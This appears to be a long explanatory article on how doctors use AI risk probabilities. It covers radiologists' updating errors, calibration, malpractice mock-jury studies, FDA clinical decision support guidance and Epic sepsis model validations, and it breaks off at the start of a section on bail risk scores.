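The radiologists recorded their own probability for each condition on a slider labelled with terms from radiology reports, such as "unlikely" and "possible". Unless they had ruled the condition out, they also recorded whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers used both answers to estimate how the radiologists weighed false alarms against misses. In the median estimate, a false alarm was half as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold for recommending treatment or follow-up at a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33%.

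Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, who had seen both the X-ray and the patient's history. A participant who was right when the specialists were wrong would count as mistaken, but the results were similar under several other standards.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' own reached 0.88. Yet showing the AI's probabilities to the radiologists did not improve their average accuracy. The average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they had not ignored the AI. They also took about 4% longer per case. By contrast, showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

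Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a probability close to zero and less accurate when it gave one in the middle of the range. Their accuracy also rose when they had been unsure and fell when they had been confident that the condition was absent, which resembles the pattern among experts in the skin study. Extra information should not make people less accurate on average if they use it correctly, so the losses suggest that the radiologists made mistakes in combining the AI's evidence with their own.

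### Counting the same evidence twice

An invented case shows how this can happen. It is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a patient is ill divided by the probability that the patient is not. Under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among ill patients than among the rest.

Suppose 20% of the patients sent for an X-ray have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a cloudy patch that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. She then reads that the patient has a fever and a cough, a combination that is twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in others, even among people with such a patch.

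| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 20% |
| Patch | 1/4 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Patch and symptoms | 1 × 2 = 2 | 67% |

The AI analyses only the X-ray and shows 50%. That figure is based entirely on the patch, which the radiologist has already counted, so she should stay at 67%. If she treats the figure as independent evidence, she will multiply her odds by four again because 50% is well above the usual 20%, giving odds of 8, or a probability of 89%.

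The mistake can even move her in the wrong direction. Suppose she had put the chance of pneumonia at 80% after studying the patch. The AI's 50% is still above the base rate, so if she treated it as independent evidence, she would raise her estimate to 94%. But a lower second reading of the same X-ray should normally make her less sure. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists in the experiment raised their own probabilities on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

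Agarwal and colleagues call this double-counting "signal dependence neglect". They also found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which they call "automation neglect". Their model of both errors is:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who updated correctly would have b = d = 1 and would use a likelihood ratio adjusted for the overlap with what she already knew. The version that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26, d = 0.88 and a likelihood ratio that was not adjusted for the overlap.

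With these weights, the radiologist in the invented case ends up with odds of 4^0.26 × 2^0.88, or about 2.6, a probability of 73%. This is fairly close to the correct 67%, because the low weight on the AI offsets most of the double-counting. If the AI had instead picked up a faint shadow that she had missed, the evidence would be new and the correct answer would be 89%. She would still end up at 73%, because she responds to the AI's number in the same way whether or not it adds anything to what she knows.

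The paper proves that a person whose only mistake was underweighting the AI's advice would benefit less from it but could never do worse with it than without it. Double-counting can explain the losses. The researchers compared the correct update with the one each radiologist would make by ignoring the overlap. In 25% of readings, ignoring the overlap understated what the AI added, and showing the AI's probability reduced the average error by 9.5 percentage points. In 22.5%, ignoring the overlap moved the update in the wrong direction, and showing the probability raised the error by 4.2 points. In the other 52%, the update was in the right direction but could be too large, and the error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by how often they occurred, these effects almost cancel out.

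The estimates of b and d depend on the assumption that the radiologists' unaided probabilities capture everything they took from the X-ray that the AI might also have used. Nobody can check this assumption directly, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. The treatment effects come from random assignment and don't depend on the model.

Results also varied among radiologists, and 48% did improve with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues note that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve. They cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), which reanalyzed their data and found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy.

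### Why calibration may not be enough

A better-calibrated AI would not necessarily have solved the problem. A decision-maker who relies on the tool alone can act on calibrated probabilities, but the radiologists also had information the AI lacked. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that, in such cases, even a perfectly calibrated probability can make it impossible for a sensible person to reach the best decisions. Roughly, a sensible person who would treat a patient given certain levels of her own confidence and the AI's would also treat when both were at least as high.

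The following table gives invented figures for 250 patients, some of whom have pneumonia.

| Doctor's own view | AI shows 40% | AI shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 15 of 50 ill (30%) | 5 of 50 ill (10%) |
| Suspicious | 25 of 50 ill (50%) | 85 of 100 ill (85%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of the 100 patients it gives a 40% probability of illness are ill, as are 90 of the 150 it gives 60%. The doctor's judgement is also informative, since 73% of the patients she suspects are ill have the illness, compared with 20% of those she thinks are probably well. But the AI gives high probabilities to patients with old lung scars, and the doctor knows from the records who has them. When she doubts that a patient is ill and the AI shows 60%, a scar has usually raised the AI's figure.

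If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, her treatment threshold is 20%. Among the patients she doubts, she should treat those at 40% and leave those at 60% untreated, which hardly any doctor would think of doing. If she treats both groups or neither, her total loss for these 100 patients is 80, compared with 55 under the best rule.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition called human alignment to exclude such cases. It requires that if the doctor's confidence and the AI's are both at least as high in one group of patients as in another, the illness is at least as common in that group. The table violates this condition because, among patients whose illness she doubts, the illness is less common when the AI gives 60% than when it gives 40%. If the condition holds, some sensible rule is the best possible rule. If it fails by no more than a small amount α, the loss per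 patient under the best sensible rule is at most α × (C_miss + 1.5 × C_false_alarm) higher than under the best possible rule.

Developers can meet the condition by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the screen would show a doubtful doctor 30% instead of 40%, and 10% instead of 60%. The doctor would have to enter her estimate before seeing the AI's, and the developer would need enough past cases at each level of confidence.

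The practical benefit of this may be modest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with a card game and 703 participants. In each round, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, then saw a calibrated AI probability and could change the guess. The researchers varied alignment by skewing which cards people saw. When their first guess was not the best one, people in the better-aligned groups then made the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. In the worst-aligned group, recalibrating the AI to people's own confidence improved the rate by only about 2 points. A hospital could recalibrate its software but can't rearrange the evidence its doctors see, so the smaller figure is more relevant.

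### Dividing the cases between radiologists and AI

Agarwal and colleagues instead conclude from their results that a hospital should often have either the AI or a radiologist decide alone. For each possible case of airspace opacity, they used the AI's probability to work out whether the decision should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see that probability. They weighed the harm from diagnostic errors against a cost of $10 for each reading by a radiologist.

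If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost all cases. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over the cases where the AI is uncertain, up to about half of the total, and decide most of them without seeing its probability. Seeing the AI's probability makes radiologists more accurate when it is close to zero, but the AI alone is more accurate still, so few cases are best decided by a radiologist who sees the probability. If radiologists updated correctly on the probability, many more cases would be best decided this way, so training might change this division of cases.

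The calculation covers one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist checks an X-ray for many. Radiologists may also read differently once they know that the AI has taken the easy cases, a possibility the paper leaves for later work. Regulators have mostly approved these tools to assist doctors, not replace them. When the AI decides without a doctor, the hospital would have to explain both the result and the rule that sent the case to the AI.

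Radiologists may also reject an AI's results less often as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of its positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned to trust a good tool, or they may have started checking it less carefully, and agreement rates can't show which. Some still rejected half of the positive results, and a wrong rejection can lead to a lawsuit.

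### How mock jurors judge a disagreement with AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in the journal NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The jurors received different information about whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. These are the results for the brain bleed:

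| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned its false omission rate | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of an AI's negative results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to imagine AI as infallible, and that they sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That may well explain verdicts where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, but it fits the fall from 50% to 33% less well, because there the two agreed. Jurors may have reasoned instead that if the AI seldom misses a bleed and missed this one, the bleed must have been hard to see.

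When the AI has flagged a bleed, the error rate that matters is the share of its flags that are false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 19 of those 20 along with 49 normal scans. Then 72% of its flags are false alarms. A juror who knows only that the AI is "95% accurate" will probably think a radiologist who dismissed a flag was reckless, even though most flags are wrong.

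How the radiologist worked also affected the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment by the same team, in which 282 people considered a similar missed bleed, with the same injury to the patient in each version. According to Penn State, nearly 75% of jurors found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then with it. Reading the scan first without the AI would also produce the independent estimate that multicalibration needs.

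Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had already asked a similar question about treatment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). A sample of American adults read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

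Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves, so doctors' views matter more there than the public's. The table gives the average ratings, where a higher number means the decision seemed more reasonable.

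| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public (Tobia and colleagues) | US public (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 | 4.80 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

These ratings suggest that malpractice law would not discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, contrary to legal scholars' fears. Rejecting advice to give the high dose did not clearly improve doctors' ratings in any group, even though it meant giving standard care. Doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose received the lowest average rating in every group.

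Both lines of research found a penalty for rejecting advice that turned out to be right. To measure it, Bernstein and colleagues asked for a verdict on a missed fact, while Tobia and colleagues asked for a rating of a treatment choice. Even the harshest average rating was close to the middle of the scale. Tobia and colleagues also predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as the technology became more common. So far, the penalty for rejecting standard-dose advice in the American ratings has instead fallen, from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two surveys used different wording and excluded different numbers of people, so part of the fall may be unrelated to attitudes to AI.

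These jurors learned that an AI had flagged something or recommended a dose, but none of them had to interpret a probability for the individual patient.

### A recorded probability as evidence

Suppose a hospital's software shows a 12% chance of a collapsed lung and stores that figure with the time. The radiologist reports a normal X-ray, but the patient has a collapsed lung. The patient's lawyer can show a jury that the radiologist had a warning on her screen, and can ask what probability she would have needed to see before ordering a second scan. If missing a collapsed lung is 19 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, that threshold is 5%, and she should have ordered the scan.

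She can also use the 12% figure in her defence. If the software is calibrated, 88 of every 100 patients with that figure do not have a collapsed lung, and she may have seen something in the history that made this patient's risk even lower. A binary flag would not have shown the probability. But she can use this defence only if the hospital has records of how often patients at 12% had a collapsed lung, and if she noted her reasons at the time. A recorded figure of 1% would help her more directly.

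Longer lists of possible diagnoses increase the doctor's legal risk. A prediction set that contains the true diagnosis for 95% of patients will usually contain the one a doctor missed, so a lawyer will nearly always be able to show that the right answer was on the screen. The doctor could reply that the set also contained several wrong answers, but jurors who know how the case ended may give that little weight. To protect herself, she might order tests for everything on the list. A hospital that followed Agarwal and colleagues and hid the AI's probability in uncertain cases would still face legal risk, because if the software had calculated a high probability, the patient's lawyer would ask why the hospital withheld it.

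*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that most legal experts still hold the doctor responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. It adds that a doctor could be negligent for ignoring such tools if using them becomes part of standard care. Neither principle establishes how far a doctor may depart from a stated probability, or how high it must be before a reasonable doctor has to act on it.

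It is unclear whether any court had ruled on this question by late 2026. *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie about the 2026 jury experiment, describes the legal questions about AI in clinical practice as largely unanswered. It also notes that most malpractice suits against radiologists never reach trial. Lawyers therefore have to settle these cases by guessing what a jury would do, and mock-jury experiments are some of the only evidence they have.

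## The US rule that separates a list of options from a directive

Courts hearing malpractice suits examine a tool's advice after a patient has been harmed, whereas device regulation determines whether the developer must satisfy a regulator before selling the tool. In the United States, this depends partly on the form of the output. Software that gives doctors a ranked list of treatments can fall outside device regulation, but software that specifies which treatment to give is normally a medical device.

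### The four criteria in the Cures Act

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a category that has long included some software. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. One kind is software that supports clinical decisions, provided it meets four criteria. The agency explains how it reads them in the current edition of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January:

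1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
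4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

Software has to meet all four criteria. The first rules out tools like the skin-lesion and chest X-ray networks, regardless of how they display their results. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses an image and ranks possible diagnoses.

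The agency reads the third criterion as covering software that offers information and options, but not software that gives a specific output or directive. For example, a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, meets the criterion, but an instruction to start one particular drug does not.

The fourth criterion explains why Congress could leave such software unregulated. A doctor who can see the basis for the advice can check it against the evidence and what she knows about the patient, doing some of the work a regulator would otherwise do. If she can't see why the software recommends drug A, nobody is checking the recommendation. The exemption therefore covers only advice to professionals, and software that advises patients or their carers directly still counts as a device.

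The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating what the software is for and which inputs it needs, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data for the patient. Two of the agency's examples are programs that rank approved treatments by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies, and their lists could look identical on a screen. The first ranks chemotherapy drugs and is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, the basis of the ranking and the studies that best match her patient. The second ranks treatments for depression and is a device because it doesn't supply the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

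In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly.

The legal test is what the developer intends the software to make possible. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but the exemption does not require evidence that doctors actually carry out the review. The software is still exempt even if every doctor in a hospital reads only the top line of the list.

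### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on these criteria in September 2022. That edition treated both a single answer and a risk probability for a specific disease as device outputs. A developer could offer a ranked list of three antibiotics without FDA review, but needed review to offer the one antibiotic that suited the patient or the patient's chance of having a stroke.

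The FDA replaced this text on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. The new version still says that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion". The new version omits the general statement about risk probabilities, and its examples of enforcement discretion include some risk scores, such as an estimate of a patient's risk of death or complications within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant.

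| Output for a professional, if the software otherwise qualifies | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments | Exempt | Exempt |
| One recommended treatment | Device | Device, but no enforcement if it is the only appropriate option |
| Risk of a specific disease or event, not urgent | Device | Device, but no enforcement in the FDA's examples |
| Advice for an urgent decision | Device | Device |

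The FDA's reasoning behind the last row has changed, which the table does not show. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth. The agency offers enforcement discretion only to software that meets every criterion except the third, so urgent tools do not qualify.

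Congress has excluded exempt software from the definition of a device, but software under enforcement discretion is still a device and subject to the legal requirements for devices. The FDA has only said that it does not intend to enforce them. Its guidance binds neither the agency nor the public and gives nobody any rights, so the FDA could withdraw the policy in a later edition. An exemption is more secure, though the health secretary can remove it by formal order, after public comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

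The new policy removes an incentive in the 2022 text for a developer with one good recommendation to add two poor ones, which would have produced the pseudo-choices that worried Faas and colleagues. But someone must now decide when only one option is appropriate, and in practice the developer will decide first. The FDA accepts a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but gives no numerical threshold.

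Suppose a model estimates that a breathless patient has a 93% chance of pneumonia and a 6% chance of a blood clot in the lungs. A developer might call the clot highly improbable and show the doctor only "pneumonia". But if missing a clot is 24 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, the doctor should order the scan whenever the chance of a clot is above 1/(1 + 24), or 4%. She could work out that this patient needs a scan if she saw the full list with its probabilities.

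### A cardiovascular risk score and its two exceptions

One of the FDA's examples of enforcement discretion is software that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood level of the hormone BNP to predict their risk of cardiovascular events.

The software meets the first criterion because it uses the finished BNP result from the laboratory and does not process the test's raw signal. It meets the second because all its inputs are ordinary medical information. It fails the third because it gives one specific output. It can meet the fourth because the doctor can look at the same few facts and has time to consider them. The score therefore remains a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the rules against it.

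The first exception is a version that predicts events in the next 24 hours. According to Faruq and Deoras, it fails the fourth criterion, even though it could have the same inputs and the same screen. If the screen shows an 8% risk over ten years, the doctor can measure the patient's blood pressure again, read the supporting studies and discuss treatment at the next appointment. But with an 8% risk over the next day, she has to decide immediately whether to admit the patient.

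This distinction is reasonable, but it has the awkward effect of making the agency concentrate on the score whose errors are easiest to find and leave alone the one whose errors could go unnoticed for longest. A hospital can check a 24-hour prediction the next day, but has to wait ten years to check a ten-year one. The best defence of the agency's approach is that an error in the 24-hour score can kill a patient before anyone can correct it.

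The FDA does not say how many days make a prediction urgent. It extends enforcement discretion to its example of a 90-day transplant estimate, but not to software that uses daily readings, such as heart rate, to predict whether a heart-failure patient will need hospital care, because it considers that decision time-critical.

The second exception is a version that also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction. Faruq and Deoras say that it fails the first two criteria. It fails the second because medical information has to matter to the patient's care in a way that accepted sources support, and the variants' relevance is unproven. It fails the first because the FDA counts genetic sequences and files of variants as patterns, so proving that the variants matter would not necessarily be enough. The agency treats software as a device if it recommends approved treatments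 from a file of a patient's variants. It exempts software in which a doctor enters the mutation result from an authorized lung-cancer test, where the test, a regulated product, has already turned the raw data into a finding.

The example also shows a weakness in the line between options and directives. A risk score fails the third criterion and a ranked list passes it, even though the score is less directive. A doctor given an 8% risk must still choose a threshold and a treatment, while a ranked list has already narrowed her options. The rule makes sense for a command such as "start a statin", but it works poorly for probabilities, and the 2026 policy only partly corrects this.

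### Whether advice without a directive preserves judgment

The exemption is based on the assumption that professionals will use their own judgment if software informs them without directing them. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this assumption with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts.

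Each participant read summaries of eight calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They were told to call the police if they thought the man might become violent and to send medical help otherwise. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Some participants had no AI advice. Others had advice from a language model, which the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either directive, recommending police or medical help, or descriptive, flagging some calls for risk of violence and leaving the others unmarked.

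The table gives the results for clinicians as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio of 1.54 means the odds of calling the police were 54% higher.

| Effect on the odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased AI, directive | Biased AI, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man is African-American | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Man is Muslim | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
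| AI suggests the police | – | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Clinicians showed no clear bias without the AI, but became biased when a biased model gave them instructions. When the same model only flagged a risk, they largely ignored the flag. Non-experts showed the same pattern, so clinical training gave little protection.

The last row is the strongest evidence that wording matters, because the two intervals are far apart. The evidence that flags prevented racial bias is weaker, because Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately and the clinicians' intervals for African-American men overlap considerably. The summaries also stated the man's race, which may have made participants guard against their own prejudices.

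A format that protects people from a poor model can also stop them benefiting from a good one. With the unbiased model, clinicians followed directive advice (odds ratio 2.74) more than flags (1.57), and non-experts hardly responded to flags (1.18).

In the experiment, describing a risk influenced people less than telling them to act, which is an argument for treating risk scores more leniently than commands. The result supports the FDA's distinction less directly than it may seem to, because neither form of advice was a list. A flag is a single output, and the agency names an alarm for a life-threatening condition as an example of a device.

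*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared information alone with information plus recommendations. The 35 participants, nearly all doctors, came from six American health systems. In each of 12 simulated cases, they had to decide whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had to answer no later than 30 seconds after a recorded voice finished presenting the findings.

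In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a screen collected the findings and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the rest, the same screen also showed a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment after the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Participants were more likely to be right with both information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80). Information alone did not clearly improve on no support (odds ratio 1.26, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.98). But the direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive (1.44, from 0.96 to 2.14), so the experiment does not show that the recommendations caused the improvement.

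The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. Many participants settled on an answer while the recording was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. These early answers were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% in cases with information alone, although the screens worked the same way up to that point. A few participants corrected early mistakes after seeing a recommendation, which removed some wrong answers from the 64% figure, but there were too few corrections to explain the whole gap. Chance or the mix of cases probably explains part of the apparent benefit.

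Participants rarely changed their minds after seeing a recommendation. Correct recommendations appeared in time for 203 decisions. They led participants to correct a wrong answer 15 times, but in 51 cases participants kept the wrong answer they had already given. Incorrect recommendations appeared in time for 71 decisions, and participants switched to a wrong answer afterwards only twice. Participants relied on the advice too little more often than too much, perhaps because it came late.

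Before the experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues asked 19 doctors at a children's hospital what such a screen should show. Seventeen wanted recommendations and 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive the treatment. Only three wanted information about the model's development, and only three about its performance. The FDA expects developers to supply both kinds of information so that professionals can review the advice. The survey suggests that doctors may not read this information even when it is supplied, although it concerned emergencies and doctors with more time might answer differently.

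Another design removes the recommendation and shows the evidence for and against each option. Its supporters hope that people will think through the options themselves. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested this design on 375 members of the public in Germany. For each of four people, participants estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income, given 20 facts such as age and education. The table shows the average Brier score, where lower is better, and the average time per estimate.

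| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, through buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the order of the scores may be due to chance. The evidence clearly slowed people down and, judging by their own accounts, did not make them reason more for themselves. When asked how they had decided, people without AI mentioned about three of the 20 facts on average, while those who could request evidence mentioned 1.6.

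Kornowicz contrasts this result with a 2024 experiment by Le and colleagues, in which people classified house prices. Seeing evidence for several hypotheses improved their decisions without slowing them down. The two experiments differed in the task, the display of evidence and the payment. Kornowicz's model, with a Brier score of 0.178, was also little better than his unaided participants, so people had little to learn from it. Neither experiment provides much evidence about doctors.

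None of these three studies tested the case that the exemption mainly covers, in which a professional with enough time reads a ranked list of treatments. Two concerned emergencies, where the FDA doubts that anyone will review the advice. The skin-lesion experiment with the altered network is closer in one respect, because participants saw every option. Their accuracy still fell when the network put a wrong diagnosis first, which does not support the rule's premise.

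### The Epic sepsis model

A doctor's review of the advice is also of limited use if the numbers are wrong. The best-documented American case is a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. Independent researchers then tested the model on other hospitals' patients, a procedure called external validation. Several validations, including one published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, found that the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it and that its risk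 estimates were badly calibrated. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies with more than 900,000 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One probable cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected those suspicions.

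In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems that had tuned it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. For each system, the researchers found the cut-off score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

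| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients above the cut-off who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUC was in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the same score meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

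The table also allows a rough check on calibration. If the scores were accurate percentages, at least 37% of the Emory patients who reached 37 should have developed sepsis, but only 25% did. At MetroHealth, 20% of the patients who reached the cut-off of 35 did. The gaps at the other two sites were small, but in the same direction. Early treatment may have prevented sepsis in some patients, which would make the scores look too high. Wong and colleagues describe the scores only as reflecting risk, so Epic may not intend them as percentages, but a doctor who sees "37" on a scale from 0 to 100 could easily read it as 37%.

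The last row of the table is explained by Epic's advice not to rely on scores in the first hour if no blood count has come back. Because of this advice, the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. The AUCs therefore measure the model's performance on the remaining patients. At Michigan, nearly a third of sepsis cases had no reliable score before the illness began.

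False alarms remained common. For every patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have had to assess between 21 and 35 alerts, depending on the site. By the threshold formula, if 1 in 21 alerts is correct, responding is worthwhile on average only when a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 35 is correct, a miss must be more than 34 times as bad. Such ratios may be reasonable if the response is a quick check by a nurse, but hardly if it is a course of strong antibiotics. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would have substantially reduced the number of alerts, but only a small share of those remaining would have been correct.

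Wong and colleagues did not study whether the model saved lives. The four systems also switched from the old version's alerts to the new version's during the study, and those new alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it is, although the rate of sepsis at the four systems did not change.

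### Who has to detect a miscalibrated tool

A doctor can't easily notice a calibration error from her own patients. Suppose a tool gives 20 of them a 30% risk each, and four fall ill instead of the expected six. With a perfectly calibrated tool, four or fewer would fall ill about 24% of the time, so she learns very little from this. But if 400 of a hospital's 2,000 patients at 30% risk fall ill, instead of the expected 600, chance is not a plausible explanation. Professionals doing the review described in the fourth criterion can catch other faults, such as a missing blood count or a patient unlike those in the original studies, but they can't tell from it that the tool's 30% should be 20%.

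The developer is accountable for the accuracy it claims. The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software describe their validation results, but it does not specifically ask for evidence of calibration, and it does not review exempt software before sale. A developer's own figures are not enough, since Epic's claims held up for the second version but not for the first. A developer also cannot publish a single accuracy figure for a tool that is tuned separately for each hospital.

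The hospital is the only party with both the scores and the outcomes for its own patients. Wong and colleagues urge hospitals to validate the model locally, and note that many health systems adopt sepsis tools without doing so. This is professional advice, and the FDA's guidance, which is for industry and the agency's own staff, does not make it a legal duty. By Epic's count, more than 100 organizations still used the original model in August 2025, nearly three years after the company released its replacement. A hospital that still uses the original has chosen to keep a tool with a poor published record, and should be able to explain why.

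Local checks also become harder once a tool is in use. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the useful warning will appear in the records as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues note that there is no standard way to handle the effect of alerts on doctors' behaviour. Ideally, they would have tested both versions at the same time without sending alerts to staff, but this was not feasible because the four systems depended on the models for patient care.

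## Risk scores and recommendations in bail decisions

In courts that use risk scores, as in hospitals that use sepsis alerts, acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends, and on what terms. The judge can accept a promise to return to court or demand a deposit of money, known as cash bail. A defendant who can't pay stays in jail, so nobody can check a prediction about what he would do outside.

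### From a criminal record to a recommendation

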